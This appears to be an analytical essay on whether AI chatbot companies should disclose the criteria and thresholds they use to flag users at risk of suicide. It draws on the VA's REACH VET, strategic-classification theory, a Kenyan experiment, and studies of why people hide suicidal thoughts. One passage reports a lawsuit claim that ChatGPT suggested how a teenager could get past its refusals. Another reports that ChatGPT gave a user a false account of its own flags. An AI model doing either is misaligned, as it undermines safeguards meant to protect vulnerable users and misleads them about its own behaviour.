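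The original model's most serious problem was its poor overall accuracy, not any single variable. Its developers emphasised that patients in the top tier died by suicide at 30 times the average rate, but did not report precision. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, calculated it for five months of 2018. On average the model flagged 6,276 patients a month, of whom about three died by suicide within 30 days, a precision of 0.05%. About 179 VA patients in total died by suicide each month, so the model missed 98% of them.

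These figures make the model look worse than it was. There were so few deaths that even a perfect model flagging that many people could not have exceeded a precision of about 3%. When Harris and colleagues also counted suicide attempts, precision rose to 5% and the share of cases missed fell to 86%. "30 times the average" and "98% missed" describe much the same model, and a company free to choose between them would publish the first. Nobody could have worked out the second figure from the list of variables. Harris and colleagues, who are VA researchers, could calculate it because they had the program's own scripts and the patients' death records.

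The VA has also published evidence on whether a flag helps the person flagged, which none of the chatbot companies has done. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared six-month changes in flagged patients with those in patients just below the threshold, then subtracted the same difference for 2014 and 2015, before the program existed. The program was associated with a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt and with fewer psychiatric admissions, but not with fewer deaths.

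Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years and again found no effect on deaths. They could easily have missed a small effect, since they estimated that detecting a 10% difference in suicide risk would take about 1.4 million patients.

### Tests that psychologists keep secure

Psychological tests are an exception to this openness. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires members to protect the security of test materials, including manuals and questions, but researchers still publish studies of how well the tests work.

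The best-known dispute over this rule concerned the Rorschach test, in which a psychologist interprets what a person sees in ten inkblots. In June 2009 James Heilman, an emergency doctor in Moose Jaw, Canada, added all ten to Wikipedia's article on the test, which also listed the most common answers. The images were out of copyright in the United States, and a popular book had printed outlines of them in the 1980s. Psychologists protested that Heilman was ruining a test with decades of research behind it. Bruce Smith, who led an international Rorschach society, told The New York Times that the danger was more that a coached person's results would be meaningless than that they would trick a psychologist into a wrong diagnosis.

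Wikipedia kept the images. There is little evidence of damage since then, and it comes mostly from role-play. In an experiment by Schultz and Brabender (2013), volunteers pretended to be parents trying to make a good impression in a custody dispute. Those who had first read about the test online gave more of the common answers, which count as a sign of conventional thinking. Smith's worry was therefore reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show how many real patients look up the inkblots beforehand, or how often this has led a psychologist to a wrong conclusion.

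Keeping the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire secret would not help, because a patient who wants to hide suicidal thoughts can see what the ninth question is about and answer "not at all." The Rorschach test, however, depends on people not knowing what their answers mean. Some chatbot signals, such as a plain statement that the user wants to die, are as obvious as the ninth question. Others, such as a gradual change in tone, are more like Rorschach answers, and publishing them could make them less useful.

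### What a company would have to publish

A company that followed these norms would publish much more than definitions with its detection taxonomy. For emotional reliance on a chatbot, one entry might look like this, with all the details invented:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Attachment to the chatbot that displaces relationships, work or sleep |
| Signal | The user repeatedly cancels plans in order to keep chatting |
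| Evidence | Two surveys, neither of which followed users over time |
| Strength of evidence | Low |
| Signals rejected | Hours of use, which mostly picked out people using the chatbot for work |
| Test | Clinicians judged 5,000 ordinary conversations without seeing the system's verdict |
| Results | Sensitivity 70%, precision 40%, with separate figures by age, sex and language |
| Effect on flagged users | Not yet studied |
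| Authors' interests | Five of nine authors work for the company |
| Outside comments | 63, published with replies |
| Version | 2.1, with a list of changes and the date of the next review |

A company that publishes its criteria should include the signals it rejected. Critics of REACH VET, the VA's suicide-risk model, asked why it left out sexual trauma, and the reason came out only in an interview. The company also has to test its criteria on ordinary conversations, because a sample in which half the users are in trouble would inflate precision, as it did in the emergency departments. If the company thought a signal was too easy to fake, it could withhold that one, as test publishers do, and still publish the rest.

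The main practical difficulty is that AI criteria can change faster than clinical guidelines. NICE's 2022 guideline replaced ones from 2004 and 2011, whereas OpenAI can rewrite the policy its Safety Reasoner applies without retraining the model. Waiting for a full systematic review before each change would be impractical, but a company could publish a new signal immediately with a low evidence grade and a deadline for testing it.

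Many criteria would keep a low evidence grade for years, because researchers have studied suicide for decades but have only recently begun to study delusions that involve chatbots. Publishing the grades would let outsiders check that a company doesn't message parents based on a poorly supported signal.

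## How people respond when a decision rule is made public

A decision rule can stop working once people know it, which is the usual argument for keeping flagging criteria secret. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned how the government decided who qualified for a public programme. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. The paper also cites an experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. People could do this without giving up a television, and a chatbot user can similarly write differently without feeling any better.

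Credit scores held up better: they still predicted defaults seven years after Fair Isaac published the factors behind them. A good payment record is slow and expensive to fake, which suggests the damage from publishing a rule depends on how easily people can change what the rule measures. Researchers have built a model around this idea, and one team has tested it on real people.

### A worked example with two thresholds

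The study of rules that people try to get around is called strategic classification. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, set out the standard model. A person with features $x$ moves to whichever $x'$ gives the highest value of

$$h(x') - \alpha\, c(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the data the system would receive if the person behaved naturally, and $x'$ is the data they give it instead. The decision, $h(x')$, is +1 if it goes in their favor and −1 otherwise. The cost of changing from $x$ to $x'$ is $c(x, x')$, and $\alpha$ is the weight the person gives to that cost. Turning a −1 into a +1 gains them 2, so they will not make a change whose weighted cost, $\alpha c(x, x')$, is more than 2. If the cost is the size of the change, they will move by at most $2/\alpha$.

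Suppose a chatbot scores each user for signs of suicide risk and flags scores of 6 or more. The users at risk are exactly those whose true score is at least 6. Users would rather not be flagged, and $\alpha$ is 1, so they can lower their score by up to 2. The numbers in this table are invented, with far more people at risk than in reality to keep the arithmetic simple.

| True score | Users | Threshold 6, secret | Threshold 6, published | Threshold 4, published |
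|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 9,000 | No flag | No flag | No flag |
| 4 up to 6 | 700 | No flag | No flag | No flag if they change what they write |
| 6 up to 8 | 200 | Flag | Escape by changing what they write | Flag |
| 8 or more | 100 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The secret rule makes no mistakes, provided nobody guesses it. Once the company publishes it, a user with a score of 7 tones down their messages, lowers their score to 5.9 and avoids being flagged. The other 199 people in that band do the same, and sensitivity falls from 100% to 33%.

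The company can recover by lowering the threshold to 4. The user with a score of 7 can lower it only to 5, so the system flags them again. But now a healthy user with a score of 5, perhaps a novelist with a gloomy plot, has to write more cheerfully to avoid a flag. If all 700 people in that band do so, the rule is perfectly accurate again. Hikri and Rosenfeld measure the effort this takes as social burden, the average effort that people who deserve a good decision must make to be sure of getting one.

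The remedy works only if those 700 people know about the rule and respond to it. Loan applicants have a reason to find out what lenders look for, but a healthy person chatting about a novel probably doesn't know that a threshold for flagging suicide risk exists. If none of the 700 change their behavior, the system flags 1,000 people and is wrong about 700 of them, so its precision is 30%.

### How secrecy can hurt the designer too

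A company might try to get the benefits of both by lowering the threshold to 4 and keeping it secret. Suppose users wrongly believe that the threshold is still 6. Someone with a true score of 7 lowers their score to 5.9, and the system still flags them. Someone with a true score of 5 thinks they are safe and changes nothing, so the system wrongly flags them. The same happens to all 700 people in that band, who would have avoided the flag had they known the rule.

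Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this loss the "price of opacity", which is the error rate when the rule is secret minus the error rate when it is public. In the example it is 7 percentage points, because secrecy adds 700 mistakes among 10,000 users.

They also prove that secrecy must raise the error rate if the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5% of people, and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can go from wrong to right, because the published rule made only that many mistakes. The remaining 7% or more must go from right to wrong, so the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

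Ghalme and colleagues tested how much accuracy a rule might lose by being kept secret, using 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an American lending site whose data include the social connections between its users. They simulated borrowers who saw other people's details and results, guessed the rule and adjusted their own applications to fit it. When borrowers had few examples to learn from, the secret rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the published one. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points less accurate.

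One simulated borrower would have got a loan if she had not changed her application. Nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged what the lender wanted, changed her details to match, and was refused too. Keeping the lender's rule secret did the most harm to people with few contacts to learn from.

The result depends on what the company does and what it knows. In this model, the company builds a rule that allows for gaming, keeps it secret, and assumes that people will respond as if they could read it. If it knew exactly how people misunderstood the rule, it could design around their mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the secret rule did better. If borrowers didn't react at all, an ordinary secret rule was about as accurate as the published rule that allowed for gaming. This matters for chatbots because many users may never think about flags. The case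 against secrecy is strongest when people suspect that a rule exists and act on bad guesses about it.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, look at a designer who handles one person at a time and can revise the rule after each decision. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to an average of past ones, with older rules counting for less. The paper gives upper limits on how many mistakes the designer could make in the worst case. Hiding the rule can multiply that limit by

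$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{or} \quad k,$$

depending on the circumstances. The first quantity grows with people's memory. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a rule from ten rounds before the latest one still counts for about a third as much, and the multiplier is 10. The second, $k$, is the largest number of different starting points that people could disguise as the same thing. If users could turn 20 different kinds of message into one bland sentence, $k$ would be 20.

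Part of the reason is that when a rule is public, people who can see that no change would help them have no reason to disguise themselves, so the designer sees them as they are. If they have to guess the rule, they may disguise themselves anyway, and the designer then can't tell which of the $k$ starting points they came from.

These limits describe the worst case for designers whose methods involve no randomness. The paper also assumes that some available rule would classify everyone correctly even after they had responded to it, and that the designer learns the correct answer after every decision. A chatbot company usually doesn't, so it would struggle to improve its rule this way whether or not the rule was public.

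Hikri and Rosenfeld study partial disclosure, in which a company publishes several possible rules, one of which is the real one. They assume that people are so cautious that they will change their behaviour only if the change would work under every rule on the list. In one test on artificial data, accuracy was 88.4% when one rule was published, 94.5% with two and 99.2% with three. Because they designed the data so that three rules would fit it well, we can infer little about real systems from the size of the gain.

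They also used real data on employment in the United States, though again with simulated responses. Accuracy rose as they allowed more ambiguity, then levelled off once their method stopped using the additional ambiguity allowed. When they instead added ambiguity to a rule already trained for full disclosure, accuracy soon fell to about 50%. A company therefore can't expect the same benefit from describing an existing rule vaguely.

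Hiding only the threshold does less. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that it has the same effect as making it harder for people to change, so it can't raise accuracy above what the best rule would achieve if nobody changed. In the chatbot example, that would still be enough if users were cautious. Suppose the real threshold is 6, and the company says only that it lies somewhere from 4 to 6. A cautious user with a score of 7 can't get below 4, so they give up and are flagged. A healthy user who has never heard of the rule is no longer flagged, as they were when the threshold was 4. But a less cautious user with a score of 7 might go down to 5.5 and escape the flag. Someone frightened of what a flag might lead to could well take that chance.

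### A field experiment in Kenya

All of these results rest on simulated or idealised people. The Kenyan experiment, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe more fully in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), involved 1,557 real people. Some lenders in Kenya decide how much to lend by analysing how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded people's phone use and paid them according to what their phone use suggested about them.

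Researchers first paid people to change one phone habit at a time, for example by offering 12 shillings for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each habit. Payment had 49 times as much effect on the number of texts people sent as on the number of people they called during working hours.

They then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that a participant was, say, a high earner. They randomly varied two things:

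- Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with a calculator that showed how much different habits would earn them.
- Some faced a standard rule, built on the assumption that people would go on using their phones as before. Others faced a rule that allowed for how easily people could change each habit.

In the income challenge, for instance, the standard rule favoured people with more calls and penalised those who sent more texts. The adjusted rule gave sent texts almost three quarters less weight, because people can easily send fewer.

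The researchers measured accuracy by how far each payment was from what the person should have received, given their actual income or other characteristic. These are the typical errors across all the challenges:

| Rule | Secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Built to expect manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard rule with a disclosed rule designed to account for manipulation raised it by only 9.3%. In the 2020 version of the paper, this second figure was under 8%. Both estimates are rough, with standard errors that suggest plausible ranges of about 11% to 35% for the first and about 1% to 18% for the second.

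Among participants who didn't know the decision rule, about 61% of the estimated changes in habits went in the opposite direction from the one it rewarded, compared with 26% among those who had seen it. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to mean much alone, but the pattern fits the idea that people who don't know a rule often respond to it in the wrong way.

There are several reasons not to apply the percentages to chatbots. Everyone in the experiment wanted a cash reward, and the worst outcome was a smaller payment. The researchers limited each rule to three habits so that people could read it on a small screen, whereas a classifier may draw on thousands of patterns in a person's writing. The rules were also weak to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and a typical error of $3.78 was about as large as the average payment.

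The groups were small for any single challenge. People who saw the standard income rule produced only 90 weekly results, and those who saw the adjusted one produced 74. The adjusted rule did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The evidence that it was more accurate comes from combining all the challenges.

The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) reports separate results for participants who had not been paid in the first stage to change any of the habits used in the rule they later faced. For this group, the standard rule did no worse when disclosed, with an error of $4.68 compared with $5.12 when secret. The estimates are uncertain enough that disclosure may still have made the rule less accurate, but some of the 23% loss may have depended on earlier practice.

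The experiment's most useful lesson for a chatbot company may be that building a rule that expects manipulation requires knowing how easily people can change each signal. The researchers in Kenya could measure this by paying people to send fewer texts, but no ethics board would let a company pay suicidal users to disguise their messages. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payment. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured results. A company that asked its clinicians which signals were easy to fake would probably get some useful answers, but it couldn't rely on them.

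### How secret rules leak

A decision rule rarely stays secret if people can see its results. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who spent several months studying a phone-based lender, using 30 SIM cards to see which patterns of use qualified for a loan. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. In Germany, campaigners tried to work out SCHUFA's credit formula by asking the public to donate their credit data, long before the bureau published its new score.

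ChatGPT users did something similar in September 2025, without any plan or special tools. OpenAI had announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, but had not told users when this would happen. People who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many were fond of, noticed that some replies no longer sounded like it. They compared examples online and found that the change tended to follow emotional messages. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, then confirmed that the company was testing a system that could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics. He added that ChatGPT would say which model was active if a user asked.

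Users had worked out a category, a consequence and a rough idea of the signals, but not the threshold or the full list. Many who complained said they were not in distress, and they resented a change that they had not chosen and that OpenAI had not pointed out at the time. An explanation from the start would have told them little that they didn't soon discover themselves.

Users can easily spot a change of model because it is immediate and visible. Human review is much harder to detect from outside, so the criteria that trigger it could stay secret for longer, at least until the company sends an alert. Even when a rule is secret, a patient fraudster or an active member of a ChatGPT forum can learn a good deal about it, while someone who uses the chatbot alone has only their own experience to go on. Secrecy may therefore do least to stop the people most determined to get around the rule.

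Companies that rely on secrecy usually also retrain their systems to catch up with what people have learned. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this using their estimates from Kenya. After about four rounds of retraining, the standard rule was nearly as accurate as the one designed to account for manipulation. Further rounds made it less accurate, as each new version responded to the last round of manipulation and led to a different one. A rule for predicting intelligence eventually did worse than it would have without retraining.

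### Why flagging differs from lending

In the models, everyone wants the same decision. This is a reasonable assumption for loans, but some people who are thinking about suicide want someone to notice. A user may have named a trusted contact hoping the chatbot would reach that person if things got bad. If the company published its criteria, such a user could write plainly enough to be sure of an alert. For such a user, $h$ in the formula would be +1 for a flag, and publishing the rule would make the system more sensitive.

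Other users don't know they are at risk. Allan Brooks had no reason to look up the signs of a delusion while he still believed the fate of the world was in his hands. Someone who feels invincible after two nights without sleep is unlikely to plan how to avoid a flag. Publishing the criteria would not lead people in this state to disguise anything, but it might help a friend or relative who recognises them in the list.

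These differences can change which threshold is best. Suppose that a third of the 200 users with true scores from 6 up to 8 want to avoid a flag, a third want one and a third don't know they are at risk. (These shares are invented too.) If the company publishes a threshold of 6, about 67 people escape a flag instead of 200, and sensitivity falls to 78% instead of 33%. Lowering the threshold to 4 would catch those 67 again, but it could also wrongly flag up to 700 healthy people who had never heard of the rule. A lender might accept that trade because its applicants notice the rule. For a chatbot, lowering the threshold could easily do more harm than the evasion.

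The other big difference is that rewording a message is much easier than building up a payment history, which favours keeping the criteria secret. If users could lower their score by 6 instead of 2, the company would have to set the threshold at 0 to catch everyone at risk, and it would then flag every user. When faking a signal takes no effort, no threshold can separate the users at risk from the rest. But a person who hides their distress from a chatbot also gives up the chance to talk about it, which may be why they opened the chat. Studies of suicidal patients are a better guide than loan data to how people weigh that loss.

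The theory also counts every mistake equally. When so few users are at risk, a system can miss all of them and still have a low overall error rate. A company comparing secret and public rules would therefore have to measure sensitivity separately and give each missed user extra weight.

### Misuse by other people

In all of these models, only the people a rule classifies respond to it. But a list of signs that a writer is lonely, confused or under 18 could also help a fraudster or a sexual predator decide whom to approach.

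How much a published list would help a predator depends on what it contains. A predator already knows that a child is likely to mention school, and doesn't need a company's definition of loneliness to recognise a lonely post. A less obvious signal would be more useful, especially one a company had found by analysing millions of conversations and shown to be accurate. A predator generally can't read other people's chatbot conversations, but could look for the same signs in public posts. Working software would make that much easier than a written description, because it could sort through thousands of posts automatically.

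Publishing the criteria for estimating age carries a further risk on services that separate teenagers from adults. An adult who knew which signs the system relied on could imitate them, be wrongly flagged as a teenager, and gain access to teenagers. A company that checked only for teenagers posing as adults would miss this.

Publishing the criteria could also help a violent partner, who could forbid the victim to mention the subjects that lead to an alert, or search the victim's phone for them. But the victim would need much the same information to judge whether it was safe to confide in the chatbot.

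Publishing a list of the people a system has flagged is far more dangerous than publishing the criteria it used. The leak of TikTok's rules let disability groups challenge the company's policy, but bullies could have used a published list of its "special users" to find targets.

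## Why people in distress hide it, and what disclosure changes

Many suicidal people never mention how they feel, but models of gaming rest on the assumption that everyone gives the system something to classify. A user who asks for help with a cover letter and says nothing about wanting to die is concealing distress, whereas one who writes about despair but tones it down to stay below a threshold is evading detection. A system may still detect evasion from other signals, but it has almost no evidence of distress when a user conceals it.

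Publishing the criteria could help users evade a flag, because evasion requires knowing or guessing the signals and thresholds. Hiding distress requires no such knowledge, since a user who believes that any mention of suicide will bring the police can simply keep quiet. An accurate account of the consequences might change that user's mind if the truth is milder than they fear.

### What people who hid suicidal thoughts were afraid of

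About half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to a review of 22 studies described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which they expected even for mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment were the second most common reason. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

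Blanchard and Farber concluded that clients weigh the risks and benefits of speaking, but may exaggerate or misunderstand the risks. A client who hides a passing wish to be dead for fear of being locked up is probably mistaken about what would happen. Blanchard and Farber therefore recommend that therapists explain, fully and in plain language, what triggers hospitalisation.

That advice works only for people whose fears are exaggerated. Someone with a firm plan to die may be right to expect to be hospitalised, and an honest explanation would confirm it. A client who wants the threat "reduced or controlled" may want to know the rule, or may want a different rule. Blanchard's *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Farber supervised, gives similar results for 107 people, many of whom asked for assurances or explanations about their chances of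 being hospitalised. The two samples may well overlap, so this is hardly independent confirmation. The dissertation's sample also mixed mild and severe cases in unknown proportions.

Young people who hide suicidal thoughts often worry about who else will find out. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of these, 39% had not told the professional about the thoughts, although more than 80% of the whole group had told somebody. The most common reason was concern that the professional would not keep it confidential. This was given by 133 people, or about 70% of those who had not told the professional, if only they answered the question. Two thirds of all participants said they would be more likely to speak if they knew the information would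 stay confidential, but a chatbot that sends alerts can't honestly promise that. Another 61 people said the professional had never asked, and a chatbot could ask without publishing anything.

Jokes about the fear of hospital are also popular. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026) analysed 98 of the most-viewed TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors, which had more than 73 million views between them. Of the 90 that gave a reason for lying, 31 presented honesty as something that gets punished. Seventeen were about wanting to avoid hospital, and nine described ending up there after telling the truth. The search terms selected people who lie, so these proportions are weak evidence about patients in general. But someone who has never seen a therapist might get ideas from such videos about what happens to people who are honest. Another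 28 videos were about sparing other people's feelings or seeming well, and publishing the criteria would not change those reasons for lying.

Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *I just held it to myself*, interviewed 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or after a birth. One had told her therapist about her suicidal thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them, because "you don't want to tell them so much that they hospitalize you". She was evading a threshold that nobody had published, by guessing roughly where it was and staying below it. Others denied everything because they feared losing their child. One participant said she would have answered "no" to a question about suicidal thoughts because she didn't recognise herself in the word. She wasn't hiding anything, and a published definition with examples might have helped her.

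### Explaining the limits of confidentiality first

Therapists commonly explain at the outset when they would have to break confidentiality. Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues (2025), in *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, interviewed 17 clinicians at American clinics for service members, veterans and their families. Many had changed this explanation because clients expected to be hospitalised if they mentioned suicide at all. They now spell out the threshold for recommending hospitalisation, say that outpatient therapy can address suicidal thoughts, and promise no surprises. Several stressed doing this at the first meeting and repeating it often.

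The clinicians believed that this built trust, but the interviews included no clients and did not measure whether more of them spoke up. McGillivray and colleagues also favour explaining the limits. They cite studies in medical settings where this explanation made young people less likely to hide symptoms or avoid care.

Researchers who monitor suicidal people through their phones have accepted a similar duty. In the *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, every expert who voted agreed that researchers should tell participants whether their answers can trigger an intervention, including a breach of confidentiality.

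Chatbot users arguably need the explanation more. A therapy client at least knows that a professional is listening, while a chatbot user may have no idea that a person could ever read the conversation. An invented company might write:

> You can talk about suicidal thoughts here. We will not contact anyone just because you mention them. If we see signs that you may be about to act on them, a trained reviewer may read the conversation. If the reviewer is seriously concerned, we will tell you and then notify the contact you chose.

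This notice gives the consequences and describes the threshold in words, but it doesn't list the signals. Therapists similarly explain that the risk must be imminent without listing the remarks that would convince them it is. Clinical practice therefore supports publishing consequences but is a poor precedent for publishing signals.

Such a notice is hard to time. A therapist can explain the rules in the first session, but someone may open a chatbot to plan a holiday and mention despair eight months later. By then they will have forgotten anything they read at sign-up, and a notice straight after their first dark remark could feel like a warning to stop. The chatbot could explain the rules whenever a user asked, but ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks a false account of its own flags, so a company would want its chatbot to answer from a fixed text.

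Parents may also want a rule that teenagers would dread. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), one participant thought a chatbot should treat talk of suicide just as a counsellor would, while a parent wanted to be told about any suicidal message ("100% contact me"). If a company adopted the parent's rule and explained it honestly, it would confirm a teenager's fear that her parents would be told.

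### When people knew that an answer could lead to a call

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, came closer than anyone above to observing what people do when they know that certain answers will prompt a phone call. They recruited adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts and asked them to rate those thoughts on their phones three times a day for 30 days. If someone rated wanting to die or thinking of taking their own life at 3 or more out of 5, the research team phoned within 12 hours. The team had explained the procedure beforehand, including that it would not send emergency services on the basis of answers alone.

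Of the 81 participants who later recalled having suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey, 48 (59%) said they had understated or denied them at least once. Participants who had considered doing so gave these reasons:

- 70% to 80% did not want the researchers to contact them;
- 50% to 55% feared that emergency services would come to check on them;
- about a third feared involuntary hospitalisation.

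None of the 78 calls or text conversations that the team completed led to a police visit or a hospital stay.

This suggests that explaining the rules may not be enough. However, the experiment had no uninformed group, so people might have hidden even more without the explanation. The threshold was also low, and the most common objection was to the call itself. Participants were right to expect a call, so an explanation that corrected false beliefs about hospital would not remove that objection.

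Participants also suggested what would have made them more comfortable being honest. Of the 43 who gave a usable answer, 23 wanted the researchers to drop some part of the safety procedure or make it optional. Six stressed the importance of detailed information about the procedure, and one of them wanted to know more about the threshold for a call. Three said that knowing the team would check in had made them more comfortable. Softening the consequences would apparently have made more of these people comfortable than explaining them better.

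### Evidence that people evade

Knorr and Ammerman cite an earlier phone study in which 22% of participants understated their suicidal intent, commonly to stay below the level at which researchers would step in. Apart from that study, the best-known evidence of evasion comes from systems that block content, and it applies less well to chatbot flags than it first seems to.

In 2012, Instagram began blocking searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and putting warnings on others. *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities* (Chancellor et al., 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to altered versions of the restricted tags, which became more elaborate over time. The communities around the altered tags showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for eating disorders, and their posts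 carried more tags about self-harm.

Users didn't need a published list to know which tags to alter, since anyone could search for a tag and see whether it was blocked. They also altered tags to find one another, a motive that someone alone with a chatbot doesn't have. The altered tags may have attracted the most committed members, so the blocking didn't necessarily make anyone worse.

In their lawsuit against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents say that their 16-year-old son got past ChatGPT's refusals by giving false reasons for his questions, and that ChatGPT had suggested how. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The safeguards he got around limit ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's systems still flagged hundreds of his messages, so the case is poor evidence that users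 evade flags. If his parents are right that ChatGPT suggested the method, keeping the criteria secret didn't stop him from learning it.

In both cases, people learned from refusals and blocked searches. Human review is harder to notice, so publishing the signals that trigger it could increase evasion more than these cases suggest.

### How much more openly people would have to speak

Publication could lead more people to speak openly and also lead more of them to evade. Whether the system then detects more people depends on the product of four quantities:

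$$\text{detections} = \text{people at risk} \times \text{share who speak openly} \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share who do not evade}$$

Here, "speak openly" means raising the subject at all. Sensitivity is the share of users flagged among those who raise it and don't try to evade detection. Suppose 1,000 users are at risk and sensitivity is 80%. All the numbers in this example are invented, but the 50% in the first row is close to the share of people with suicidal thoughts who admit them when asked.

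| Policy and response | Speak openly | Do not evade | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 50% | 95% | 380 |
| Published, and fears ease | 60% | 85% | 408 |
| Published, and fears stay the same | 50% | 85% | 340 |
| Published, and fears grow | 40% | 85% | 272 |
| Published, and fears ease but evasion is common | 60% | 70% | 336 |

With 15% of users evading, publishing detects more people than withholding if the share who speak openly rises above

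$$\frac{0.50 \times 0.95}{0.85} \approx 56\%.$$

Sensitivity cancels out, so a better classifier would not change the answer. If 30% evaded, open speech would have to rise to about 68%.

The fourth row describes a real possibility. A teenager who never imagined that anyone read her chats could be horrified to learn that a reviewer might text her mother. The frank account would give her a reason to hide things when she had none before.

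The totals also don't show which people the system detects and which it misses. In the second row, publishing the criteria makes the system detect 68 people who would otherwise have said nothing but miss 40 who now evade detection, for a net gain of 28. If those 40 are the ones closest to acting, a company might reasonably consider this a bad trade. Counting each of them twice would turn the net gain into a net loss.

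### What chatbot users have told researchers

Most research on concealment is about what people hide from human therapists, and much of it relies on people's own opinions about what would make them more honest. Chatbot users may differ, because some of them chose a chatbot to avoid the consequences that a flag can bring.

For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%), but 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One feared that nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, if they went into hospital. If these users learned that a chatbot can also bring in other people, they might lose their reason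 for confiding in it.

Participants still rated openness about the limits of privacy second among seven qualities of a chatbot's replies, just behind honesty about uncertainty and well ahead of warmth. A company could therefore give users the explanation they ask for, and some of them might then say less.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six possible replies to a user who says they are thinking of killing themselves. They scored the rankings as positive when someone preferred crisis resources or a handover to a person, and negative when someone preferred the chatbot to keep engaging. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. Preference for crisis resources or a handover was therefore weakest among the people a system most needs to detect.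 A company that tested its notice on ordinary users could easily overestimate how reassuring it would be to people at risk.

Users in crisis give similar reasons for choosing AI. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. A third said they had feared judgement from other people, and more than half had never tried a helpline. Most had mainly used ChatGPT, which did not yet have alerts to parents or trusted contacts when the survey ran in May and June 2025. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a young person who had self-harmed said AI was "almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human".

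People who contact a crisis line may stop responding when they see that someone might actually intervene. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer guessed that about 75% of texters in high-risk situations stop replying once asked for a surname or address, but warned against treating that guess as data.

None of these researchers tested whether knowing the flagging criteria changes what people tell a chatbot, so the rise from 50% to 60% in the example is a guess. A company could measure the effect by showing a notice like the one above to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half mention suicidal thoughts. The company would also need to ask users afterwards whether they had held anything back, as Knorr and Ammerman did, because its classifier would miss people who had learned to evade it.

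### Whether being detected helps

Detecting more people in distress is useful only if the response helps them. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, participants whose suicidal thoughts had been worse than usual scored an average of 4.95 on the next survey if a researcher had checked in with them and 5.22 if not, on a scale from 4 to 20. Participants who had been feeling more cheerful than usual were less cheerful afterwards if they had received a check-in. Still, about two thirds of the participants who received a check-in thought it had reduced their suicidal thinking. Participants completed three surveys a day, so the study could have missed a benefit that lasted only an hour.

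The evidence that chatbot referrals work is no clearer. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, but those who saw this more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The survey can't show that the suggestions caused this, but for many users a flag that leads to another helpline number may achieve very little.

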